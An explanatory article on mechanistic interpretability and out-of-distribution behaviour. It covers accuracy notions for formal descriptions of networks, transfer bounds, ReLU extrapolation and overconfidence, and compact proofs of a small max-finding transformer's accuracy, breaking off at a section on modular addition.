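# What an accurate formal description of a neural network says about its behaviour outside the training distribution

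## What an accurate description of a network claims about new inputs

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure runs the network on many examples and gradually adjusts the weights until most outputs are correct. No one writes the resulting program, and it is hard to work out from the weights. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to explain how a network gets from its input to its output by studying the weights and the intermediate results of the computation. For very small networks, and for some narrow behaviours of large ones, they can sometimes do this with mathematical precision. The result is a formal description, which is a mathematically stated account of how a network computes its output. It may be a theorem, a short program, a causal model or a list of the parts of the network that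 matter.

Training examples come from some limited source, and a network in use meets inputs from outside it. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system that learns to find abnormalities in lung scans from before 2019 and then has to classify scans of COVID-19 patients. Testing the system on more old scans reveals little about how it will handle the new ones. Many interpretability researchers hope that someone who understands how a network works internally could predict its behaviour in situations that no test covered. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay defending the attempt to understand networks completely, argues more modestly that the better people understand why a safety method works, the more likely it is to keep working, or at least to give warning before it fails. How far an accurate description can support that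 hope depends a good deal on what "accurate" means.

### Weights, activations and circuits

A very small network is enough to show the basic parts. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of test cases that the Alignment Research Center released in January 2026, includes a network with only ten weights. It takes in two numbers, $x_0$ and then $x_1$, and should output the position of the smaller one. (The general task is to find the second-largest number in a sequence.) The network keeps two running values, $h$, which start at zero and change with each number according to

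$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh} h_t + W^{hi} x_t),$$

where ReLU turns negative values into zero and leaves the others alone. A third matrix, $W^{oh}$, then converts $h$ into two scores, and the higher score gives the answer. The ten entries of the three matrices are the weights, which stay fixed once training is over. The values of $h$ are activations, and they differ from one input to the next.

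Language models work on the same principle with billions of weights. Most are transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of activations for each one. Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes how much each earlier token should count and adds a mixture of their activations, in those proportions, to the token's own. Between the attention steps, small ordinary networks process each token separately.

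A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that researchers believe to be responsible for a given behaviour. The usual way to check one is ablation: the researcher replaces the activity of everything outside the circuit with zeros, with averages or with activity from some other prompt, and sees whether the behaviour survives. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measure the result with a common faithfulness score,

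$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)},$$

in which $m$ is the margin by which the right answer beats a wrong one, $C$ is the circuit, $G$ the whole model and $\varnothing$ the model with every component ablated. A circuit that reproduces the full model's margin scores 1. One that does no better than the fully ablated model scores 0, and scores above 1 or below 0 are possible. The score always belongs to a particular set of prompts.

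### Three meanings of "accurate"

Let $f$ be the trained network and $g$ the description. Let $P$ be the training distribution, from which the training inputs came, and $Q$ the distribution of inputs the network receives later. Calling $g$ accurate could mean any of the following.

1. $g(x) = f(x)$ for every possible input $x$.
2. For every $x$ in a stated set of inputs, $g(x)$ is within a proven error of $f(x)$. The set is the domain of the description, and the proof, which usually comes from a computer, is a certificate.
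3. $g$ agrees with $f$ on average under $P$: for an input drawn at random from $P$, the two disagree with probability at most $e$.

The first kind of accuracy is free. The weights, together with the rule for using them, already give an exact description of the network on every input, inside the training distribution or out of it. But all anyone can do with that description is run it, which is the same as running the network. What researchers want is a description short enough to reason with that stays accurate, and the two requirements pull against each other. (Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, count shortness among the virtues of an explanation and measure it as description length in bits.)

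ARC has had trouble fully understanding even small networks. For its ten-weight network, the researchers proved that rays from the origin divide the plane of possible inputs into a few regions, and that within each region the difference between the two scores has the form $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$. They could then check the regions one at a time, and they regard this network as fully understood. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, though, so the same list for a much deeper network would be exact but far longer than the weights it was supposed to explain. The largest network that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. A substantial effort to understand a related network with 432 weights has not succeeded.

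A description with the second kind of accuracy holds for every input in its domain, however rare, but implies nothing about inputs outside it. The third kind covers all inputs and allows the description to be wrong on any of them, provided such errors are rare under $P$. Most evidence about circuits in language models is of the third kind or somewhat weaker, since a faithfulness score compares margins over a set of prompts and does not directly give a disagreement rate $e$.

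Experiments by Rai and colleagues show how much such evidence depends on the choice of prompts. One of their tasks lists which object is in which box and then asks what a certain box contains. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found using questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Rai and colleagues also compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, over four tasks and three models. Both circuits carried over to the other variant in only 43 pairs, and just one did in 86 pairs. They then ran the search on an equal mixture of addition problems and box questions, two tasks whose separate circuits do badly on each other's prompts. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, and almost all of its connections came from one or other of the separate circuits. A circuit that scores well on a mixed dataset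 may therefore combine two different mechanisms, and the network may use either of them, or neither, on a new input.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that an ablation supports a claim only about its effect on a chosen measure over the prompts in the test. If changing some activations makes a model refuse harmful requests, the finding holds for the tested conditions, but the same change may not work against a new kind of jailbreak. There is some evidence that faithfulness scores can mislead even when they are used only to choose between circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports cases where the circuit with the better score did worse on held-out behaviour.

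### How much accuracy carries over from P to Q

Accuracy on average does carry over to a new distribution to some extent, and simple arithmetic gives the amount. Let $B$ be the set of inputs on which $g$ and $f$ disagree, so that $P(B) \le e$. Suppose that no input is more than $w$ times likelier under $Q$ than under $P$, or in symbols that $Q(x) \le w\,P(x)$ for every $x$. Then

$$Q(B) = \sum_{x \in B} Q(x) \;\le\; \sum_{x \in B} w\,P(x) \;=\; w\,P(B) \;\le\; w\,e.$$

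The disagreement rate can grow by at most a factor of $w$. Goldwasser and colleagues prove the same inequality for the set of inputs on which a classifier declines to answer, and their argument works for any set. The idea goes back at least to 2010 in the theory of learning across distributions. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) lists it as the weight-ratio assumption, using the inverse ratio.

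If a description disagrees with its network on 0.1% of training inputs and $w = 50$, the two disagree on at most 5% of the new inputs, which may be tolerable. At $w = 1{,}000$, the bound rises to 100% and is uninformative.

The bound can be reached. If $B$ has probability exactly 0.1% under $P$, let $Q$ be $P$ restricted to $B$. Every input in $B$ is then 1,000 times more likely than under $P$, and the description is wrong every time. An adversary can cause this deliberately because, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out, anyone who finds a single error can repeat it. The same problem can arise without an adversary in ARC's ten-weight network. The description "it outputs the position of the smaller number" fails for about 1 in 13,000 pairs when the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, and the failures are pairs of nearly equal numbers. If a user needed the network for such pairs,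 the description could fail most of the time.

Large values of $w$ also arise easily. Suppose that inputs consist of ten independent tokens and that one particular token is twice as common under $Q$ as under $P$. The input that repeats this token ten times is then $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times likelier under $Q$, which is enough to raise the bound for a 0.1% error rate above 100%. A slightly better approach is to fix a moderate $w$, apply the bound only to inputs that are at most $w$ times likelier under $Q$ than under $P$, and add the total probability under $Q$ of all other inputs. For long texts, those other inputs may well make up most of $Q$.

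There is no bound for inputs that are impossible under $P$, because no finite $w$ satisfies the condition when $P(x) = 0$ and $Q(x) > 0$. If a network was trained only on sequences of up to 40 tokens, for example, a sequence of 41 tokens has probability zero under $P$. This holds even when $e = 0$, because two descriptions can both match the network on every input that $P$ can produce and contradict each other on everything else. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a bound that adds the distance between the two distributions to the error rate instead of multiplying the error rate, but that bound is uninformative too when $P$ and $Q$ have no inputs in common.

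If samples from $Q$ are available, the obvious check is to run the network on them and compare the results with $g$. The bound matters when nobody has the new inputs yet, or when the important ones are too rare to turn up in a sample. People who rely on the description can also refuse to use it on inputs that look unlike samples from $P$. Goldwasser and colleagues build their learning method on this kind of abstention and can guarantee few errors under any $Q$, but nothing limits in advance how many of the new inputs the method will reject.

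### Predicting a network and vouching for it

So far we have only asked whether $g$ matches $f$. To check whether $f$ does what it should, we need a third function, $s$, which gives the correct answer. A description can be perfect even if the network is useless, because it correctly predicts the network's mistakes.

When a network is nearly right, it is easy to confuse whether a description matches the network with whether it gives the right answers. ARC's 432-weight network finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. After partly working out how it does so, the researchers built a similar network by hand that reaches 99%. The handmade network is better at the task but is a flawed description of the original, because the two must disagree on at least 3.7% of inputs. Using a description $g$ to show that a network $f$ meets a specification $s$ requires showing that $g$ matches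 $f$ and that $g$ meets $s$. Under any distribution, the probability that $f \ne s$ is at most the probability that $f \ne g$ plus the probability that $g \ne s$. Researchers have used such an argument to prove an accuracy guarantee for a small transformer that finds the largest number in a list. Both steps must be justified again for out-of-distribution inputs, and often $s$ must be too, because the right answer to a strange input may be unclear.

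The word "prediction" adds to the confusion because in machine learning it normally means whatever the network outputs, while in science it means a testable expectation that follows from a theory. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. They want interpretations to make predictions in the scientific sense and to be falsifiable and reproducible. None of the four families of methods they assess meets all three standards.

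Their main example shows why a test outside the training distribution is hard to avoid. A model translates English into Spanish, and in its training data every doctor is male and every male person is a doctor. One neuron determines whether the model writes the masculine article *el*. Is the neuron active because the person is a doctor, or because the person is a man? On the training data the two descriptions agree everywhere, so both have $e = 0$. They disagree about a female doctor, and they disagree about whether the model has a bias. No amount of further accuracy under $P$ can decide between them. (Researchers have seen the same kind of failure in practice, with simplified copies of a transformer that matches brackets.)

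How much a person could ever predict in this way is disputed. One reader of *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* objected that answering a question about a network with certainty requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in it would change the answer, which takes nearly all the detail of the network itself. This seems right as an objection to complete understanding, but it has less force against narrower predictions, such as how ARC's networks respond to larger inputs. These networks add no constants at any step, and ReLU commutes with multiplication by a positive number, so multiplying all the inputs by 1,000 multiplies every activation and score by 1,000 and leaves the answer the same. A network's accuracy on Gaussian inputs a thousand times larger is therefore exactly what it was before, even though numbers in the thousands practically never occur under a standard Gaussian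 and the transfer bound gives no useful guarantee there. This holds even for the 432-weight network, which nobody fully understands.

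## ReLU networks far from their training data

ARC's small networks respond predictably to enlarged inputs because they add no constants at any step. Most networks do add constants, so multiplying their inputs by 1,000 can change the answer. Every ReLU network, whatever its training data, is still predictable in a weaker sense. If the input keeps moving away in a straight line, the output changes at a constant rate from some point on.

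A ReLU unit applies ReLU to a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, called the bias:

$$\mathrm{unit}(x) = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b).$$

A ReLU unit is off where $w \cdot x + b$ is negative and on where it is positive. Its output is linear in each state, in the loose sense that allows a constant term, and its graph bends where the state changes. If we fix which units in a network are on, each unit outputs either zero or its weighted sum, so the whole network reduces to a single linear formula, $f(x) = Vx + a$. Each pattern of on and off units has its own $V$ and $a$. With $N$ hidden units there are at most $2^N$ patterns, so the network has finitely many linear pieces. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives $V$ and $a$ in terms of the weights and describes the region where each piece applies.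 That region is the set of inputs that satisfy $N$ linear inequalities, one per unit, so it is convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it.

Each region is convex, which means it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. A line that leaves a region therefore can't re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line crosses finitely many boundaries and then stays in the last region it enters, which must be unbounded. From there on, the network is exactly linear along the line.

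### A unit that never switches on in training

A network with one input and two hidden units shows how much can depend on where the last bend lies:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 1000\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10).$$

Suppose that the training inputs range from 0 to 1. On this interval the first unit outputs $x$ and the second outputs 0, so the description "$f(x) = x$" is exact. It remains exact up to $x = 10$, where the second unit switches on. Above 10 the network computes $1001x - 10{,}000$, so $f(11)$ is $1{,}011$ instead of 11. The description also fails for negative $x$, where $f(x) = 0$.

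Anyone who reads the weights can see the second unit and work out where it switches on. Deleting the unit would leave the network's outputs on all training inputs unchanged, so neither those outputs nor ablation tests on those inputs would reveal it, and a circuit found through such tests would omit it. Further training on the same inputs would not remove it either, because gradient descent changes a weight only if a small change would affect the training error, and no small change to this unit's weights does. Weight decay, however, a common addition that steadily shrinks all weights, would eventually remove it. The example is artificial, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce a dormant unit with such a large weight.

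Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2021), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, give a similar example with a single unit. For any positive number $a$, the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + a) - a$ equals $x$ for every input from 1 upwards, but is flat below $-a$. They also prove that if two ReLU networks of the same shape agree on a set of inputs, and both meet certain conditions there, then they have the same weights up to reordering and rescaling that leaves the output unchanged, and so agree everywhere. One condition is that every unit switches on or off somewhere inside the set, which the dormant unit does not do. The result also requires that no hidden layer has more units than the layer before it, and that the two networks agree throughout a continuous region, so a finite sample of inputs is not enough. If the kind of function is unrestricted, agreement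 on the training range does not determine behaviour outside it, as *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) also points out.

In a deep network, the place where a unit switches on depends on all the layers before it, so it is hard to find by inspection. Along one chosen line, though, an algorithm can find every bend. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents such an algorithm, ExactLine, which goes through the layers in order and splits a line segment wherever a unit changes state. For a fixed number of layers, its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network, and it often takes seconds on networks with over 60,000 units. Sotoudeh and Thakur applied it to a network that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. As the distance of an approaching plane varied, the network recommended a weak left turn except over one stretch,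 where it recommended a strong left turn. Their comparison plot, made from a finite sample of distances, had missed that stretch.

ExactLine needs a segment with two ends, and a segment from 0 to 9 would miss the bend at 10. But the same calculation works on an endless line. On the outermost piece found so far, each next-layer unit's weighted sum is a linear function of distance, so one equation gives the point where it crosses zero. Covering all directions at once is much harder. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that just counting the regions is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, so there is probably no efficient method that works for every network.

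### Classifiers that become certain

For classifiers, the straight-line argument has a consequence that holds in almost every direction, with no need to find the bends. A classifier computes a score $f_k$ for each class $k$ and usually converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_r e^{f_r}}.$$

A classifier's confidence is the largest of its softmax probabilities. Along a straight line away from the training data, every score of a ReLU network is linear in distance after the line's last bend, so the gap between two scores with different slopes grows without limit. With two classes, a gap of 7 already gives a confidence of 99.9%.

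Hein and colleagues prove this as a theorem. Suppose that in every region the rows of $V$ all differ, so that no two scores respond identically to the input. Then for almost every input $x$, the confidence on $\alpha x$ approaches 1 as $\alpha$ grows. The exceptions are inputs in directions where the steepest scores tie. The condition on $V$ fails where all the units are off, for example, because the scores are then constant. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates the condition.

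They tested the prediction by multiplying images of random noise by increasing factors until the network was 99.9% confident. They also tried a training method that enforces low confidence on noise and on small modifications of it. The first two columns of figures below are average confidences and the last two are median multipliers.

| Training images | Confidence on test images | Confidence on noise | Multiplier, ordinary training | Multiplier, low-confidence training |
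|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.991 | 0.463 | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.980 | 0.720 | 28.1 | 49.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 0.949 | 0.825 | 8.1 | 45.3 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 0.751 | 0.614 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

The special training never prevented the effect, though it delayed it greatly on MNIST and not at all on CIFAR-100. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, does not prevent it either, because the gaps between them still grow without limit.

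This prediction covers inputs arbitrarily far from the training data and follows almost entirely from the form of the network. But the theorem does not identify the winning class, which depends on the $V$ of the outermost region and therefore on the weights. Actual images also cannot be scaled up indefinitely, because pixel values have a maximum. However, when Hein and colleagues forced the multiplied noise back into the valid range, the ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

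Avoiding the conclusion requires a different kind of classifier. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) replaces the last layer's fixed weights with a Gaussian distribution over possible weights. Both a score and its uncertainty then grow with distance from the training data, which can keep the confidence below certainty. A follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), points out that such networks can still be overconfident far from the data, though less so than ordinary ones.

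### How soon a trained network becomes linear

Nothing so far limits how far out the last bend may be, which depends on the weights that training produces. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) study an idealised case called the neural tangent kernel regime, in which an infinitely wide network starts from suitably scaled random weights and learns by gradient descent in infinitely small steps. For a two-layer ReLU network with a squared-error objective, they prove that the slope along any direction from the origin comes within $\epsilon$ of a constant at a distance of order $1/\epsilon$, so ten times the precision requires roughly ten times the distance. An infinitely wide network can have infinitely many linear pieces, so its output may approach a straight line without ever becoming one.

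The predictions of finite networks seem to become linear much sooner than the theorem requires. Xu and colleagues trained networks of various depths and widths and fitted straight lines to their predictions outside the training range. $R^2$ was always above 0.99, and the predictions became linear almost immediately beyond the data.

A network that becomes nearly straight far from its training data can match a target function there only if the target is nearly straight too. In the experiments, networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. With suitable settings, they could extrapolate the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which has a bend at zero in each coordinate but is straight along every ray from the origin. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) add in *Exactness at Inference* that the training data must contain all the target's bends. A ReLU network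 can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth exactly, but if its training data covers only three of them, it will not produce the other forty-seven.

Even a linear target requires the right data. Xu and colleagues prove, in the same idealised setting, that the network learns a linear function everywhere if the training distribution covers every direction from the origin and there are enough examples. In $d$ dimensions, $d$ perpendicular vectors and their negatives are enough. Errors were much larger when the researchers restricted some coordinates to one sign or held one coordinate fixed. The two-unit network has the same gap in its data, since its training inputs include no negative numbers, and "$f(x) = x$" fails for negative $x$.

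These theorems describe what training tends to produce. They make the unit at 10 implausible in a network trained in the usual way, but someone could have edited a particular network or trained it differently, so ruling the unit out requires checking that network's weights.

Later work has qualified this result. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kim, 2025) considers the reverse case, where the training data are very far from the origin and the new input is close to it. The idealised network then extrapolates quadratically, so even for that network, distance from the data is not enough to determine how it extrapolates. A finite ReLU network is still piecewise linear near the origin and could follow a quadratic only approximately.

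Behaviour far from the training data also depends on the choice of unit. Many transformers use GELU, a smoothed ReLU. A GELU network can grow in both directions, although a single GELU unit grows in one and flattens in the other. Rocha and colleagues trained a GELU network to compute $x^2$ on inputs from −3 to 3, and far outside that range its output grew in both directions, with slopes of about 5.5 and −5.9. At $x = 200$ it returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000. Of 15 such networks, 14 grew in both directions, and the other, which had only positive input weights, flattened out on the left. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) proves that a one-input network with tanh or sigmoid units, which level off on both sides, approaches a constant exponentially fast. A survey, *Hadamard product in deep learning* (2025), describes networks that multiply activations together and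 can extrapolate to some non-linear functions.

### Moderate shifts, normalization and attention

In practice, most unfamiliar inputs are things like photographs in a new style or reviews by new customers. These are not extremely large and may well lie before the last bend, where the straight-line argument does not apply. Experiments on such inputs seem to show the opposite of what that argument predicts for very large ones. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text models on eight datasets. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions drifted towards a constant close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input, which for a classifier means falling confidence.

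Kang and colleagues explain the drift by arguing that weights respond mainly to the directions that training inputs occupy. Unfamiliar inputs match those directions poorly, so their activations shrink from layer to layer until the biases dominate the output. Rocha and colleagues attribute the contrast with unlimited growth partly to softmax, whose outputs cannot exceed 1. But softmax cannot explain why Kang's findings differ from Hein's, because Hein's classifiers also use it and their confidence still approaches certainty. The size of the input looks like a better explanation. In the table above, all four ordinary networks are less confident on noise of normal brightness than on test images, but they become almost certain when the noise is bright enough. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, and do not claim to know exactly when the drift occurs.

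Many modern networks also contain layer normalization, which subtracts the mean from a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. Because of the division, the network is no longer piecewise linear. The division also removes most of the effect of scale, since multiplying all the values by 1,000 multiplies their standard deviation by 1,000 too. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that with a single such layer, the output of an infinitely wide, fully trained network, averaged over random starting weights, stays bounded at any distance from the data. Without one, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit.

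The bound depends on the training process. Ziomek and colleagues show that, across all weight settings that minimise the training error, outputs can be arbitrarily large even with normalization. The weights of any given network still bound its outputs if everything passes through the normalization, because a normalized list of $n$ values has length at most $\sqrt{n}$ and the later layers can stretch it only by a fixed amount.

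A bounded output can still be wrong. When Ziomek and colleagues trained networks on smaller proteins and tested them on larger ones, normalization raised $R^2$ from 0.31 to 0.50. But when the target was a straight line, the normalized networks' outputs levelled off soon after the training range, while the ordinary network's output kept following the line.

A transformer is not piecewise linear, even if its other layers use ReLU, because the proportions in which an attention head mixes activations depend on the activations themselves. Its inputs are also tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which cannot be scaled up as numerical inputs can. Text unfamiliar to a language model usually combines known tokens in a new way or runs longer than the training texts, and neither change moves the input outwards along a line.

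## A transformer with a proven accuracy at finding the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one layer with a single attention head. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough for a computer to try them all, and the researchers used this setting to find out whether an explanation of how a network works can replace part of that exhaustive check. They trained each network from a different random starting point on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the possible ones. The training distribution is uniform over all possible inputs. The networks' average accuracy over all inputs was 0.9992.

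### Attending to large numbers and copying them

The attention head gives each of the four numbers a share of its attention and adds up rows of a fixed table in those proportions. If the numbers are $t_1, \dots, t_4$, the score for the answer $j$ is roughly

$$\mathrm{score}(j) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{4} \alpha_i\, C_{t_i,\,j}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{a(t_i)}}{\sum_k e^{a(t_k)}}.$$

Here $a(t)$ is the attention score of the number $t$, and $C$ is a 64 × 64 table, the product of several weight matrices. The formula leaves out some smaller effects. A number's position in the list slightly changes its attention and its contribution, and a direct path that bypasses the head carries the last number to the output.

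The attention score rises by about 1.24 each time the number increases by one, so a number gets about $e^{1.24} \approx 3.4$ times as much attention as the number just below it. In nearly every row of $C$, the largest entry is on the diagonal, so attending to 50 raises the score of 50 more than that of any other number. In the list (12, 50, 47, 3), the number 50 gets about 41 times as much attention as 47, and the network outputs 50. Gross and colleagues summarise the mechanism as attending exponentially more to larger numbers and copying them.

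Their evidence comes mostly from the weights. Attention could in principle depend on both the number attended to and the last number in the list. When the researchers used singular value decomposition to split the table of attention scores into simple patterns, the strongest pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next, and it hardly depended on the last number. Deleting the effect of position on attention left average accuracy practically unchanged, at 0.9993. The copying is less consistent, since on average the diagonal entry of $C$ is reliably the largest only for numbers above 6.6.

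The mechanism is also weak when other numbers in the sequence are close to the largest. In (49, 49, 50, 49), 50 gets only 53% of the attention. A diagonal entry of $C$ exceeds the other entries in its row by about 21.7 on average. If the rows for 49 and 50 are typical, 50 scores only about 1.5 higher than 49. The direct path could reverse that result, because its entries have a typical size of 2.5.

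### From an explanation to a proof

For each network, Gross and colleagues prove a theorem of the form "accuracy over all inputs is at least $b$". A program calculates $b$ from the weights, and a written mathematical argument shows that, for any network of this design, the program never returns more than the true accuracy. The proof consists of this argument and a record of the program's run. Gross and colleagues use their explanation of the network only to find shortcuts for the program. If the explanation is wrong, $b$ comes out too low, but the theorem is still true.

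With no shortcuts, the program runs the network on every sequence and returns the exact accuracy. The "cubic" proof, whose running time grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, relies on attention taking a weighted average, which cannot be more extreme than its most extreme terms. Gross and colleagues use this to prove that checking the sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) is enough to certify all the rest. The proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the exhaustive check and establishes an average accuracy of 0.9531.

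Some of the lost accuracy comes from the way the program counts. Suppose the largest number is 40, the last is 20, and two of the first three places hold numbers below 40. If the check succeeds when those two places both hold any one of the 38 smallest numbers, but fails when both hold 38 or both hold 39, the program certifies 3 × 38² = 4,332 of the 4,800 sequences of this kind. It counts (39, 5, 40, 20) as an error even if the network's answer is correct.

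The rest of the loss comes from how the proof treats whatever the explanation leaves out. A proof has to hold for every input, so the program gives the unexplained part its worst possible value, rather than the zero or average used in an ordinary ablation. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. The cubic proof, for example, assumes that the effects of position always take their least favourable values, even though these effects are small and would often cancel out.

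Shorter proofs use more of the explanation and assume more worst cases. The "sub-cubic" proofs are too short to check every combination of three numbers. Since small numbers get little attention, these proofs treat all numbers far enough below the largest as one group and assume the worst case for it. The required gap is usually between one and five steps. The proofs do not certify sequences whose top two numbers are closer than that, which made up about 6.9% of all inputs in one network. The proofs also take the worst case for the direct path and for the attention head separately, even if no single input produces both.

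| Proof | Operations (approx.) | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive check | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.9531 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic, with cheaper bounds for attention and the direct path | 2²¹ | 0.283 |

Among proofs of the same kind, the bound tends to be tighter for networks whose attention scores are closer to the single strong pattern, although the correlation is moderate. A proven bound therefore partly measures how well an explanation fits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend using such proofs to evaluate explanations found by other methods. Even the exhaustive proof has a gap, because the theorems concern exact real numbers, while computers round their results. Gross and colleagues expect that existing methods can close this gap but leave that to future work.

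### How small errors compound

The table of attention scores is the product of four weight matrices, and multiplying them out takes up much of the time a short proof needs. To avoid this, Gross and colleagues separate the strongest patterns in each matrix from a remainder that looks like noise. They then need to bound the product of the four remainders without calculating it.

In the network they examined most closely, the product is small. It changes the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85, in units where neighbouring numbers differ by about 7. The bounds they could prove were much larger.

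| How the error is bounded | Largest possible error | In steps between neighbouring numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four remainders | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply them out, then use only the largest singular value | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Use the largest singular value of each remainder | 43 | 6 |
| Bound differences within rows, one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Use the overall size (Frobenius norm) of each remainder | 2,732 | 390 |

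Only 63 steps separate the smallest number from the largest, so an error of 390 steps would allow any attention pattern. The bounds grow because the proof does not rule out that each matrix amplifies exactly the errors the previous one produces. The actual matrices do not do this, but Gross and colleagues know of no way to show it without multiplying them out. They expect the problem to be worse in deeper networks, which have longer chains of matrices. They suggest estimating typical behaviour instead of bounding the worst case, which gives up the certainty of a proof.

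The remainders also have some structure. When the researchers replaced their entries with random values of similar size, the largest error averaged about 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13, so the actual largest error of 1.85 is unusually high. The errors are larger for larger numbers. Gross and colleagues suspect this is because a large maximum in the training data usually has more space below it, so a little noise does less harm. If so, a shift to lists of large numbers that are close together would be unfavourable, because those lists lack the space that made the errors tolerable.

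### New distributions, and inputs the theorem does not cover

The theorem covers every list of four numbers from 0 to 63, so a new distribution over such lists only changes how often each one occurs. After an exhaustive check, anyone can calculate the network's exact accuracy under a new distribution $Q$ by adding up the probabilities of the lists the network gets right. The shorter proofs can give a bound on accuracy under $Q$, because they certify many groups of inputs separately and a user can give the groups new weights. Gross and colleagues warn that this bound may be poor if $Q$ is far from uniform.

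The guaranteed accuracy on $Q$ can fall to zero, because the cubic proof leaves about 4.7% of the inputs, or roughly 787,000 lists, uncertified, and $Q$ could consist entirely of these. Even then, the network might do well. An average accuracy of 0.9992 means only about 13,400 wrong answers, so the average network gets at least 98% of the uncertified lists right. However, $Q$ could also consist only of lists the network gets wrong, and its actual accuracy would then be zero.

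The weights suggest that the network may give wrong answers on lists of small numbers. If copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, the network should often fail on the 7⁴ = 2,401 lists that contain only the numbers 0 to 6. These lists make up 0.014% of all inputs, so failing on every one would lower the network's accuracy by only 0.00014. About 55 of the 384,000 training sequences would have been lists of this kind. But someone who used the network to pick the highest of four ratings on a scale from 0 to 6 would give it only these lists. Each would then be almost 7,000 times more likely than in training, which is far too much for the general transfer bound to be useful.

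Gross and colleagues give no separate accuracy for these lists, but their weakest proofs partly test it. Two of them certify only 3.38 × 10⁻⁶ of all inputs, which is about 57 lists. Judging by how the program counts, these are almost certainly lists that repeat one number four times, where all the attention goes to the right number and only the copying can fail. There are 64 such lists, so about seven are uncertified, which fits the number of rows where copying looked unreliable. The check uses worst-case values only for the small effects of position, so it is nearly exact for these lists, and the network probably gets most of the seven wrong. For networks trained on lists of ten numbers, the same calculation gives about 33 certified lists out of 64, although those networks are 99.88% accurate on average. A low number is very rarely the largest of ten, so training includes few examples where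 it is the answer. Lists that mix different low numbers remain untested, but running a network on all 2,401 would be quick.

A list of five numbers is outside the domain. The network has learned vectors for only four positions, so it cannot process the list unless someone adds a fifth. Gross and colleagues applied their methods to lists of five, ten and twenty numbers, but trained new networks for each length. The cubic proof gave average bounds of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% for these, in under two minutes, whereas an exhaustive check for twenty numbers would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations. The proof method therefore worked for longer lists, but each certificate applies only to one network at one length.

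The mechanism supports a guess, though no theorem backs it, about what would happen if someone added the missing positions. Position hardly matters, so a copy of the average position vector would probably work for many lists of five. Longer lists would spread the attention more thinly. A single 50 gets 53% of the attention against three 49s but only 15% against nineteen, so the network would probably fail on long lists with many near ties.

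An exhaustive check is sometimes possible even with infinitely many inputs. Gross and colleagues point out that a program can calculate average performance over an infinite set if the probabilities are computable and the set is compact. The real numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends, form a compact set. The set of all finite lists is not compact, so this method does not help with length generalization.

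### Rival explanations of the same networks

The proof method has since helped to judge between competing explanations. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied small transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Such networks represent numbers as angles on a circle, at several frequencies $k$, and add the angles. Earlier researchers had proposed two formulas for the score of an answer $c$:

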